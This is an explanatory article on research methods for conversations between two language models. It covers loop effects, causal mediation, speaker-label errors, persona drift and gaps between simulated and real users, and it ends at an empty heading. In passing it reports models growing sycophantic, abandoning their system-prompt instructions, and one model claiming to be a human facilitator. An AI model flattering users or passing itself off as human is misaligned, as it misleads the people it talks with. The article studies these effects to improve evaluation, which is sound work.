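# Telling a model's own behaviour from loop effects when models converse with models

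## Why drift between two models has several possible causes

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and assigns probabilities to the ways it could continue. Software then draws one continuation at random, in proportion to those probabilities, and that becomes the reply. Researchers who want to know how such a model behaves over a long conversation need someone to converse with it. People are slow and expensive, so many studies use a second language model instead. The model whose behaviour a study makes a claim about is the target model. The model it converses with is its partner, and a partner instructed to play the human side of the conversation is a simulated user. These studies often report drift, a systematic change in some measured property of the messages over the turns. For example, the replies may grow more flattering, wander off the topic, or switch sides in an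 argument. Because both models write the conversation, a change in one model's messages may have begun in the other's.

### How such a study runs

Neither model keeps anything in memory between turns, so a controlling program holds the transcript. On each turn, the program sends the model a system prompt followed by everything written so far. The system prompt contains standing instructions, such as a persona or a position to defend, and usually goes to that model alone. The model returns one message, and the program adds it to the transcript and sends the longer transcript to the other model. A run is one complete conversation, started afresh.

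Ko and Geiping (2026) give a good example in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty. One model's system prompt contained a case for the proposition, the other's contained a case against it, and each conversation opened with a neutral remark about the topic. A third model, acting as judge, scored every message from 0 to 1 on traits such as agreement and flattery. The debaters also filled in a questionnaire about their own position after each turn. Some debates were between two instances of the same model (self-play) and others were between two different models (mixed-play).

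Other studies use the same basic setup with different components. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), the simulated user has a complete task and reveals at most one piece of it per turn, while a separate component classifies the target's replies and checks any attempted answer. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses several different "auditor" models to play the human, and uses the target's internal activations to compute how close the target is to its default assistant character at each turn.

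All of these are closed loops, meaning each side's message depends on what the other has just written. In an open loop, one side's messages are fixed in advance.

A formula shows why the closed loop makes trouble. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, write the probability of a whole conversation as a product, with one factor per message. If U stands for the simulated user's reply probabilities and A for those of the assistant (here, the target), and if u₁, u₂ and a₁, a₂ are their successive messages, then

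P(conversation) = U(u₁) × A(a₁ | u₁) × U(u₂ | u₁, a₁) × A(a₂ | u₁, a₁, u₂) × …

where the vertical bar means "given". Each factor belongs to one model. What stands to the right of the bar belongs to both. Take the target's tenth message: its probability depends on nineteen earlier messages, ten from the partner and nine from the target, and each of those nine answered something the partner had written. To find how likely a flattering tenth message is, one has to add up over all the histories that could have led there, weighting each by both models' factors. So the drift curve that a study plots is a property of the product. Replace U and leave A exactly as it was, and the curve can move.

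More transcripts from the same pairing do not solve this problem. They show more precisely how the target replies to the histories this partner helps to write, but they contain no information about the histories another partner would have written. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) gives the same two-factor split for any two processes that feed back on each other. It also notes that if the first process has no influence on the second, the second one's factor no longer depends on the first. An experimenter can create this case by writing one side's messages beforehand.

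### Five candidate causes

If the target's messages grow steadily more flattering from turn 1 to turn 20, the most obvious explanation is that the target has a tendency to flatter which takes some turns to appear. Models do have such leanings. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) staged ten-turn conversations about dilemmas between two respectable values, with three different models as the assistant. Without steering, all three favoured universalism over power (roughly, protecting others over advancing oneself) and self-direction over security. But even in this baseline, each assistant was talking to a Gemma model, which nobody had told to take a side but which may well have leanings of its own.

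The second possible cause is the partner's tendency. In the same experiment, when Liscio and colleagues instructed only the simulated user to promote a value, the assistants tended to follow. A user who promoted power reversed the assistants' leaning towards universalism, while one who promoted security only weakened their stronger leaning towards self-direction. When the user and the assistant had conflicting instructions, the side whose instructions matched the assistant's baseline leaning prevailed in most cases. Both tendencies therefore affected the same conversations, and the outcome depended on which was stronger.

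A partner can also change a model's messages without being instructed to push. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had models play clients with assigned personas and measured how well the clients' messages separated by persona, on a scale where 1 is clean separation and 0 is none. GPT-4o-mini clients scored 0.60 when talking to another GPT-4o-mini and 0.10 when talking to DeepSeek-V3.2. Simulated users have this kind of effect too. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the same models scored 0.41 points higher on sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise) when talking to GPT-4o imitations of people than when talking to the people they imitated.

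Drift can also come from mutual imitation, which arises from the interaction rather than from either model alone. Each model picks up a little of the other's tone and returns it slightly stronger. Luo and Laban use "echoing" for conversations in which one model gradually mirrors its partner. In Ko and Geiping's mixed debates, the two models' last messages were on average 23.6% closer in meaning, by a numerical measure, than the last messages of the same two models in self-play. Recursive amplification of small biases has also been proposed, but not confirmed, as an explanation for the "spiritual bliss" conversations, in which two instances of Claude end up exchanging mystical language.

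Drift may also come from the length of the transcript, which grows no matter who writes it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes the hypothesis that a system prompt loses weight as the conversation grows, and cites work by Li and colleagues (2024) in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds. According to Ko and Geiping, one model was conversing with itself in those rounds. The partner's influence and imitation therefore grew along with the transcript, which makes the result weaker evidence for an effect of length alone.

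The target's own earlier replies may also contribute to drift by committing it to a course of action. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a beginner's spreadsheet and enlarges the request turn by turn until it is a business software project. Models that have helped with each enlargement tend to go on and schedule the whole project. When given all the user's facts in one prompt, the models passed a substantial share of the cases they had consistently failed in conversation. The single prompt removes both the target's earlier replies and the partner's turn-by-turn reactions, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

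The last possible cause is a fault in the set-up, which has nothing to do with any model's character. The same line is "mine" for one model and "yours" for the other, so a program that pastes one common transcript into both prompts can blur who said what. When Luo and Laban changed only how the history marked its speakers, the echoing vanished in their human-checked sample. Averages can also mislead. *The Assistant Axis* plots a turn if at least ten conversations reached it. That minimum is sensible, but the averages for late turns include only the conversations that lasted that long, so a curve can bend just because the shorter ones have dropped out.

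### A small model of the loop

How much difference can a partner make? The following arithmetic is an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. Let x be how far the target has moved on some scale, where 0 means no drift, and let y be the same for the partner. Each side's next state is 0.5 times its own last state, plus 0.4 times the other side's last state, plus a bias:

next x = 0.5x + 0.4y + (target's bias)

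next y = 0.5y + 0.4x + (partner's bias)

The 0.5 is carry-over from a model's own earlier messages and the 0.4 is imitation. The bias is the model's own small push at every turn, which is what a study of the target usually hopes to learn about. A biased model has 0.1 and an unbiased one has 0. Both sides start at 0. The conversation has settled once the next state equals the present one, and solving for that point gives

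x = (0.5 × target's bias + 0.4 × partner's bias) / 0.09

| Target | Partner | Target settles at |
|---|---|---|
| biased | biased, reacts (self-play) | 1.0 |
| biased | unbiased, reacts | 0.56 |
| unbiased | biased, reacts | 0.44 |
| biased | fixed at 0 | 0.2 |
| unbiased | fixed at 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows describe the same conversation between a biased and an unbiased model, with a different model as the target in each row. The biased model settles at 0.56 and the unbiased one at 0.44. A study that chose the unbiased model as its target would report sizeable drift in a model with no tendency to drift.

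One cannot infer the cause of drift from the level at which the target settles. A target that settles at 1.0 might be talking to a copy of itself, or it might have a bias of 0.18 and an unbiased partner, or no bias and a partner with a bias of 0.225. Measuring the partner's settled level as well helps only partly, because in a real study the bias, carry-over and imitation of each model are unknown, which leaves six unknowns and two measurements.

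The first and fourth rows show the same biased model with a partner fixed at 0 and in self-play. With the fixed partner it reaches 0.2, which is its push of 0.1 doubled by carry-over. In self-play it reaches 1.0. The tendency is real, because an unbiased pair that starts at 0 stays at 0, but the loop makes its effect five times as large. This difference builds up over time. The target's first message is at 0.1 in both cases, and its second is at 0.19 in self-play and 0.15 with the fixed partner. The self-play level is 0.65 after ten turns and 0.88 after twenty, long after the fixed-partner level has flattened out at 0.2. The loop therefore accounts for a larger share of the headline figure in a longer study.

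The result is also sensitive to the strength of imitation. Raising imitation from 0.4 to 0.45 makes self-play settle at 2.0, ten times the open-loop figure. At 0.5 it never settles. At 0.6, mutual imitation alone makes even an unbiased pair drift without limit. If both sides happen to start at 0.01, the deviation grows by a tenth every turn, in whichever direction it started.

The loop effect may be much weaker in real conversations. Kirk and colleagues estimated how each side's score at one turn depended on its own previous score and on the other side's. For their simulated users' tendency to treat the assistant as a friend, the carry-over from the previous score was 0.58, close to the 0.5 used here. Influence between the sides was much weaker than the 0.4 used here. For sycophancy, the user's effect on the model was 0.15 when the user was a person and −0.08 when GPT-4o played the person.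 With 0.15 instead of 0.4 on both sides, self-play settles at 0.29, about 1.4 times the level without influence between the sides. With a negative value, the loop reduces drift. Those conversations were short and between unlike parties, so they do not rule out stronger coupling between two copies of one model over fifty turns, but they suggest treating a fivefold enlargement only as a possibility to test for.

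Earlier work has also found drift that levels off. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a model's word probabilities departed from those of a reference model. It fitted an equation in which the change in drift from one turn to the next is a constant plus a slope times the current drift, so drift settles when the slope is negative. The paper found stable levels rather than the runaway decay many expect. For one Llama model, the estimated level was 20.4, and reminders of the goal lowered it to 17.6.

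Their equation models only one side of the conversation. It fits the self-play row above perfectly, with a constant of 0.1, a slope of −0.1 and a settled level of 1.0. It also fits the fixed-partner row perfectly, with a slope of −0.5 and a settled level of 0.2. The first fit does not show that most of the settled level comes through the partner. A good fit to how drift develops is therefore compatible with any account of where the drift comes from.

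### Total, direct and partner-mediated effects

Most claims about a target model are implicit comparisons, such as that it drifts more than another model or more than its own previous version. The terms of causal analysis suit these comparisons well. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes the total effect of a cause from the part that does not pass through some intermediate step. In a conversation, the cause is the choice of target, the outcome is the property measured at the last turn, and the intermediate step is everything the partner writes.

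The total effect is the difference between two targets when the partner reacts freely to each. The direct effect is the difference when both receive the same partner messages, fixed in advance. The partner-mediated effect is the part of the difference that arises because the partner writes different things to the two targets. In the illustration, a biased and an unbiased target each talk to an unbiased partner. The total effect is 0.56 and the direct effect is 0.2. The remaining 0.36, nearly two thirds of the total, arises because the biased target shifts the partner, which then influences the target in turn. Pearl gives a commercial example of the same split. A firm that wonders whether to conceal a decision from a competitor wants to know what the decision would achieve "unmediated by the competitor's reaction".

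"Direct" here means that the effect doesn't pass through the partner's replies. The target's own earlier replies remain in the transcript and continue to influence the target, which is how a push of 0.1 became 0.2.

The subtraction in that example works because the illustration is linear, but it does not work in general. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if the aspirin is held at zero, but it does if the aspirin is held at a proper dose. A conversational counterpart would be a target that flatters only users who flatter first. Under a curt script it would look just like a model that never flatters, although the two would behave very differently under a gushing one. Each script therefore defines its own direct effect. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) states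 that "There are no controlled indirect effects", which here means that no script isolates the partner's share by itself.

The choice of script also affects results in practice. On the same 200 test cases, Chen and colleagues recorded a pass rate of 36.5% with a simulated user that reacted, 35.0% with user turns frozen from an earlier conversation, and 43.5% with turns built from fixed templates. The two open-loop tests used the same models and cases but differed by 8.5 points, with the closed-loop figure between them. Chen and colleagues attribute the high template figure to templates stating every fact plainly, whereas a simulated user paraphrases and sometimes leaves things out.

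Pearl offers a version that avoids an arbitrary script by holding the partner's behaviour at whatever it would have been with the comparison target. This is rarely possible with human subjects, because nobody can go through an experiment twice as though the first time had not happened, but it is possible with models. A researcher can record what the partner wrote to model B and then send those messages to model A, a procedure known as replay. Sending model B what the partner wrote to model A gives an estimate of the partner-mediated effect. The drawback of replay is that the recorded messages answer things the new target never wrote.

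*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to several agents acting in sequence. In one simulated hospital case, a clinician follows an AI assistant's advice at step 10 and the treatment fails. Overriding the advice would have given an estimated 82% chance of success. About 46% of the effect of overriding came through what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and the rest through the patient's condition. The 46% combines the clinician's later choices with the AI's, so a further step has to divide it between them to isolate the AI's share. Conversations need the same division, because changing a message alters what its author writes later as well as what the partner writes.

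Which quantity a study needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. "Model A is by disposition more flattering than model B" requires the direct effect, preferably measured under several different scripts. "These two agents will drift if we connect them" requires the total effect, measured with that specific partner. "Model A draws other models into flattery" is a claim about the partner, so the study has to score the partner's messages and show that they change with the target. "People who use model A will meet more flattery" is also a claim about a total effect, but with a human partner.

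A simulated user can stand in for a human only to the extent that it reacts as people do, and it can fail by turning into a different person, which a real human cannot do. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated 30-year-old man who meets two health coaches, one more technical than the other. The model may begin to write as a serious athlete with the technical coach and as somebody who seldom exercises with the other. Part of the partner-mediated effect would then come from the change of person.

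### When the loop is the thing to study

It is fair to object that loop behaviour is real behaviour, since deployed agents do exchange messages with other agents. Ko and Geiping say they study model-to-model debate because one agent's output becomes the next one's input. Kirk and colleagues expect such exchanges to become more common. If two copies of a model are going to work overnight on a shared task, the closed-loop figure of 1.0 describes what will happen, and the open-loop figure of 0.2 is misleading.

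The objection is correct, and it limits what "artifact" can mean. A loop artifact is drift that a study wrongly attributes to the target when it depends on the partner, the feedback between them or the set-up. The same 1.0 is a sound finding about two copies of the model talking only to each other, but it is an artifact if the paper's title says that the model behaves this way with people.

The tests are still needed when the interest is in deployed agents. The biased target reaches 1.0 with its own copy but 0.56 with an unbiased partner, so a result about "agents talking to agents" has been shown only for the agents tested. Mislabelled speakers are also still a fault under nearly any claim. The exception is when a deployed product's software mislabels them in the same way, in which case the finding is about the software.

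It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and attribute all of the drift to the loop. If fixing the partner's turns reduces the drift from 1.0 to 0.2, the remaining 0.2 reflects the model's own bias, because an unbiased model's drift would have fallen to 0.

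## Checking the set-up for lost roles and mixed-up speakers

A faulty program can produce all the drift in a study, and it is the easiest cause to check. Reading the exact text that each model received takes minutes, and repeating a small batch of runs with a corrected prompt takes little work. Tests with new partners, fixed scripts or human participants take more work, and their results mean little if one of the models was responding in the wrong speaker's role.

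### How speaker labels work

Developers train chat models on conversations in which every message is labelled "system" (standing instructions), "user" (the person) or "assistant" (the model). A chat template joins these messages into one text, with a marker before each to show whose it is. The text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Training therefore leads the model to treat "assistant" messages as its own and "user" messages as something to answer.

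When two models converse, each has the assistant role in its own history, so the program has to prepare two versions of the conversation. Suppose one model plays a client with money worries and the other plays the responder, the person the client confides in. The client's version should label the client's messages "assistant" and the responder's messages "user", and the responder's version should do the opposite. If the program sends the responder's version to both, the client model gets a history that labels the responder's suggestions as its own and the client's worries as someone else's, so the natural continuation is another suggestion.

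Luo and Laban print a conversation of this kind. The client began by complaining that financial planning was overwhelming. In its next message, it asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?", and ten messages later it was offering emotional support. The responder thanked it and carried on, so the mistake went uncorrected.

### Three explanations and one remedy

Luo and Laban propose three explanations for such failures. The first is the label mismatch. The second is that developers mostly train chat models to give help and seldom to ask for it, so a model playing a client tends to go back to advising. The third is feedback between the models, which can amplify a single slip.

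These explanations predict different results. If mismatched labels cause the slip, it should stop once the labels are corrected. If a habit of helping causes it, the slip should persist after the correction and affect the client more than the responder. If feedback causes it, the slip should weaken when the partner's messages are fixed in advance, because the partner can no longer react to it.

To prevent echoing, Luo and Laban store each message with its author's name and no "user" or "assistant" label. Just before a model's turn, the program marks that model's messages as its own and the rest as its partner's, without changing their wording or order. Luo and Laban compared this method with an ordinary shared transcript, using 50 personas with three conversations each. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of the conversations with the shared transcript, depending on which models were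 talking, and in none with the relabelled messages.

With a model as judge, the echoing rate averaged over the nine pairings fell from about 33% to about 11%, rather than to zero. The remaining 11% may well be false alarms. The judge's published precision, recall and agreement with humans imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 15% of the echo-free conversations in a comparison sample, although that sample must have consisted mostly of echoing ones. Both measures show a large fall, but the exact zero comes only from the human annotators.

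The shared transcript also created differences between models. GPT-4o-mini clients echoed in 57% to 82% of conversations and Qwen-Plus clients in 9% to 33%. The rewriting removed this gap. A study that used the original labels could have ranked these models by how firmly they keep their identity, when it had measured how they handle a confusing transcript.

Correct labels helped less with persona drift. To measure it, the program asked the client the same questions about values, coping and motivation before the conversation and at intervals during it, using side calls that left no trace in the transcript, and then compared the answers by meaning. The rewriting reduced drift for most models and questions, but made no reliable difference to drift in DeepSeek's answers about motivation. Luo and Laban point out that the rewriting may dampen feedback as well as correct the labels, so its success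 does not show how much each contributed.

### Earlier signs of role loss

Researchers knew about swapped roles before they measured them closely. In CAMEL, a framework from 2023, one model plays a user who gives instructions and another plays an assistant who carries them out. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) reproduces CAMEL's prompts, which tell both models "Never flip roles!" *Under the Surface* (2024) describes a simple check for flipped roles in CAMEL conversations. The user's messages should contain the word "Instruction:" and the assistant's should contain "Solution:". If either speaker uses only the other's word, the roles have flipped. A message with neither word is often an apology or empty praise.

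Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the first careful measurement of drift from a system prompt in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B converse for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as to reply in French or to be joyful. After the conversation, they went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and scored the new answer with a short program, such as a language detector. Across 200 conversations, the copies followed their own instructions less and less and gradually adopted their partner's.

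Li and colleagues built each agent's history from that agent's own viewpoint, so mislabelled speakers are an unlikely explanation. The remaining possible explanations are the length of the history and the partner's influence, which increased together in this experiment.

Their test question is still useful, but it can miss drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites earlier work in which models gave stable, in-character answers to direct questions while their spontaneous behaviour drifted. A study should therefore score the ordinary messages too.

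### Does echoing survive good prompting?

The largest study of lost roles comes from the software company Salesforce. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) paired 22 customer models with three seller models (66 configurations) and ran more than 2,500 conversations about hotel bookings, car sales and industrial supplies. They also tested medical consultations. A GPT-4o judge read each completed conversation and decided whether either side had taken on the other's identity.

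Echoing rates in the sales settings ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the customer model. Models that reason before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that do not, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. The absolute rates also depend on which model judges the conversations. On the same sample, GPT-4o flagged echoing in 28% of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 46%.

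In conversations with echoing, the first slip came at turn 7.6 on average, and the conversations lasted 9.6 turns on average. A typical slip therefore came near the end, when the two sides were settling the deal. In several of the published examples, customers confirm a booking as though they worked for the hotel. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that attention to the context fades as the conversation grows, but the stage of the sale could also explain the slips. Having some customers settle the deal early and others browse for longer would separate the two explanations.

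Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that echoing is not just a result of poor prompting, because it persisted under three versions of the prompt. The shortest only assigned the role, a fuller one added what the customer wanted, and the strictest also told the customer that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations under all three.

All three versions share confusing wording, which weakens the argument. In the hotel scenario, the customer's prompt calls the model a "customer agent", which can also mean somebody who serves customers. It offers the customer a commission, which is how sellers earn money. It also includes the line "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which closely resembles one in the hotel's own prompt. The strictest version describes the customer as booking a room for itself, but the shared instructions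 still describe it as booking on behalf of a human.

Chat templates add to the confusion because they label the hotel's messages "user", while the customer model's client is a human who never speaks. In one published reasoning trace, a Gemini model playing the customer refers to the wishes of "the user" and plans to report back to that user. When another customer model writes that it has saved an offer "for you", it may be mistaking the hotel for its client. If so, the model is confused about who it is addressing, which is easier to fix than losing track of its own role.

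This does not explain every case. In a medical consultation, a patient model interpreted its own blood sugar readings as a doctor would, though it had no absent client to report to. Models also differed greatly under the same prompts, with GPT-5 echoing in only 2% to 10% of conversations, so susceptibility to role loss depends partly on the model. The study shows that adding a warning to these prompts did not remove echoing, but its claim about prompting is broader than that. Testing that claim would require a prompt that simply says "You are a guest booking a room" and contains none of the seller's language.

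The best remedy in the study was structured responses. Each model had to put its role in one field and its message in another, and the program passed on only the message. Echoing fell to 9%. That figure covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini 2.5 models did not support the format together with tools, so it is not comparable with the 70% or the 32.8%, which include Gemini.

### Simulated users that forget their instructions

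A simulated user can lose its role without turning into an assistant. Dongre and colleagues give an example from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' flights and orders. The simulated user was instructed not to reveal its date of birth but did so anyway. If the test is whether the agent can manage without that information, the slip makes the task easier and can inflate the agent's score.

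The experiment kept the agent's replies fixed while comparing different user models with a GPT-4.1 reference user, so differences in the agent's replies cannot explain the drift. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 helped somewhat. The three user models' word probabilities moved 6% to 12% closer to the reference, and a judge's ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. But the larger Llama model's settled level of drift in the fitted equation rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7.

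*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares ways of restating a persona. In each of 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, one of four models played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Four judge models rated the student's recent messages on 18 symptoms, for a maximum score of 54. Without any reminder of the persona, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. By the end, the model showed too few symptoms to stand in for a student with ADHD in a study of how tutors treat such students.

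| What the student model received | When | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| Short reminder to keep to the persona | Fixed schedule | 22% |
| Short reminder to keep to the persona | When the score had shifted | 27% |
| The full persona again | Fixed schedule | 35% |
| The full persona again | When the score had shifted | 38% |
| New advice on the symptoms that had shifted | When the score had shifted | 87% |

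The timing of the reminders made no reliable difference overall. This is convenient for studies that compare targets, because a fixed schedule reminds the simulated user equally often with every target, while reminders triggered by drift would come more often with some targets than with others.

The 87% may be misleading because a separate model wrote the advice from the same symptom list that the judges used for scoring. The student may have learned to satisfy the list without becoming more convincing. All the methods also aim to preserve the student's initial behaviour, which is useful only if that behaviour was right.

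How the program delivers the reminder matters too. In this experiment, the student saw it for only one reply, and the partner never saw it. Shekkizhar and colleagues instead added the role description to the end of the agent's last message in the history. The customer model then copied the format and began writing the reminder into its replies, where the hotel model could read it.

### When neither model can stop

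Many programs give models no way to end a conversation when they have nothing left to say, and keep requesting messages up to a set number of turns. This forced continuation can fill the last third of a transcript with material that has little to do with the trait under study.

*models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes pairs of models that talked for 30 turns. Some fell into loops of farewells, and others sent single symbols or announced that the system had halted. One model observed, "we're both explaining why we're not responding... while responding". When one side had to play a user, Claude invented ways of leaving, such as closing the tab. Some of the debates staged by Ko and Geiping likewise became exchanges of thanks with less and less new content. Such endings may be attractors, which need tests with other partners, but they may also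 occur merely because the pair can't stop and the program requires another message.

Comments on the post suggest two more basic faults. In one message, Claude opened with the tag that its chat template reportedly uses for the human's turn, then claimed to be a human facilitator. A commenter suggested that the model had continued the text as a document. The same commenter asked whether some runs had used the wrong system prompt, because both models seemed to know immediately that they were two AIs.

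*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) offers a quick test for forced continuation. The researcher tells the model in the system prompt that it may output a particular string whenever it would prefer a new conversation, and that doing so will not affect the current one. The researcher can compare the messages before and after the model first uses the string. If the flattery or mysticism begins only afterwards, the turn limit is a likely cause. The program should remove the string before passing the message on, or the other model will react to it.

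Letting models end a conversation creates a different problem if the stopping rule varies between conditions. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions. Its simulated users escalate their attachment and may end the conversation once the chatbot has clearly blocked the escalation or given in to it. The control users cannot end the conversation, so they always reach the turn limit. Late turns in the escalating conversations therefore come disproportionately from chatbots that did neither, while late turns in the control group come from all the chatbots. A fair comparison uses a turn that every conversation reached.

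An automatic stopping rule can also hide a bad simulated user. Luo and Laban's program ends the conversation when the client sounds satisfied. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models keep to their assigned roles, counts it as a fault if a simulated user with a complicated problem says thanks early, because a real person would have more questions. It also flags simulated users that repeat themselves almost word for word, but not those that repeat a demand in new words.

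### Checklist

These checks need only the transcripts, the prompts and a few repeat runs.

| Symptom in the transcript | Likely fault | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated user gives advice or confirms its own booking | Wrong speaker labels | Print both models' full prompts at turn 5 and check that each model's own messages carry the "assistant" label |
| The same slip occurs with correct labels | Ambiguous role prompt | Ask an outsider to read the prompt and say who is speaking to whom, then rewrite it and rerun 20 conversations |
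| A message contains a speaker tag or lines for both sides | Template error, or the model is continuing a document | Search every message for the tags |
| Both models know from the start that they are AIs | Wrong system prompt | Save the exact prompt with each run and compare it with the plan |
| The simulated user reveals something it should withhold | Forgotten instructions | Search for the forbidden facts, then rerun with reminders on a fixed schedule |
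| The persona fades over the turns | Persona drift | Score ordinary messages early and late, and ask a test question in a side call |
| Reminder text appears in a reply | The program stores reminders in the history | Show the reminder for one reply only and delete it |
| Repeated farewells, thanks or single symbols | Forced continuation | Offer an exit string and compare the messages before and after its first use |
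| The drift curve bends where many conversations end | Unequal stopping | Plot the number of remaining conversations at each turn, by condition |

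## Comparing the simulated user with real people

A simulated user can stay in its role throughout a conversation and still behave unlike any human. A study with clean prompts and correct speaker labels may therefore report behaviour that real users would rarely encounter. The direct test is to replace the simulator with people, keep the target and tasks the same, and compare the results. Using a second simulator instead is cheaper but less informative.

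### One agent, 31 simulators and 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran this test on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout. Thirty-one models each played the customer on the same 165 tasks, and 451 adults in the United States played the same customers from the same instructions. Three separate groups of participants covered the full set of tasks, so the study also measures how much the groups differ from one another.

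The table compares people with GPT-4o, except in the last row, where the simulator is UserLM-8B, a small model trained to imitate users.

| Customer's messages | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a politeness marker | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change approach or ask for an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |
| Email addresses, order numbers and similar identifiers per message | 2.6 | 4.8 |

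In one retail task, the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if the customer had it, the order number. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Simulators also disclosed more at the start. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini wrote 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people.

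In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking, and the human customer repeated bluntly that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, apologised and moved on to a different request. The evidence that simulated users push back less is not as firm as the rest, because Zhou and colleagues counted accusing or frustrated words across all messages without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

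These differences affected the agent's results. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". But the agent completed fewer tasks with the four models trained specially for user simulation or human-like behaviour than with people. This doesn't necessarily mean those models were more realistic. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower results to poor instruction-following, and UserLM-8B sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

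Some studies also ask the simulated user to rate the conversation, which adds a second source of error. When GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1 scored the agent's human-likeness higher by 55% of the scale's range and the agent's overall performance by 18%. It was slightly harsher than people in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, ratings and success rates into an index from 0 to 100 that measures how closely simulated users match real people. One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Changing the prompt did not easily close this gap. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose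 from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The true gap may be larger than the measured one. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants played their role badly. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a human reviewer had accepted. If confused or careless participants were more likely to fail this filter, the remaining sample would show less confusion and carelessness than real customers do.

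### Errors that cancel in the average

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on the retail half of the same benchmark. They first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two papers had tested different agents with different simulators, the simulators alone could account for a gap of up to 9 points.

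Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete 18 of the tasks. To choose them, the researchers had run the agent five times on each task with a simulated customer and counted the successes. They took three tasks for each possible count, from zero to five, so the agent's average success rate on the chosen tasks was 50% in simulation. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%.

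The two averages are close because errors in opposite directions cancelled. On the hardest tasks, where no simulated run had succeeded, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people. On moderate tasks, where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded, it succeeded in 39.0% of conversations with people. Within each difficulty level, the simulated and human success rates differed by 15.1 points on average.

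The way the tasks were chosen may explain part of the error on the hardest ones. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so fresh runs with the same simulator would probably have produced some successes too. This does not explain the error on the moderate tasks. Their simulated success rate was 60%, and fresh runs would tend to raise it towards the simulated average of about 68% for all retail tasks. However, the 60% comes from only 15 simulated conversations. Choosing the tasks with one set of simulated runs and comparing real people with a new set would avoid the selection problem.

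The simulator also matched some groups less closely than others. In the United States, the average distance was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with the first group and 39.4% with the second. Among people aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in every country, the distance was 13.0 points for Standard American English speakers, 15.6 in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria, and 18.9 both in India and for African American Vernacular English speakers. Checking a simulator against one population therefore does not validate it for another.

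Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to decide who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. Human customers more often caused the failure, for example by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. A researcher who reads simulated transcripts to find the target's weaknesses would therefore misjudge them, even if the overall success rate matched the rate with people.

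### When scores move and when rankings flip

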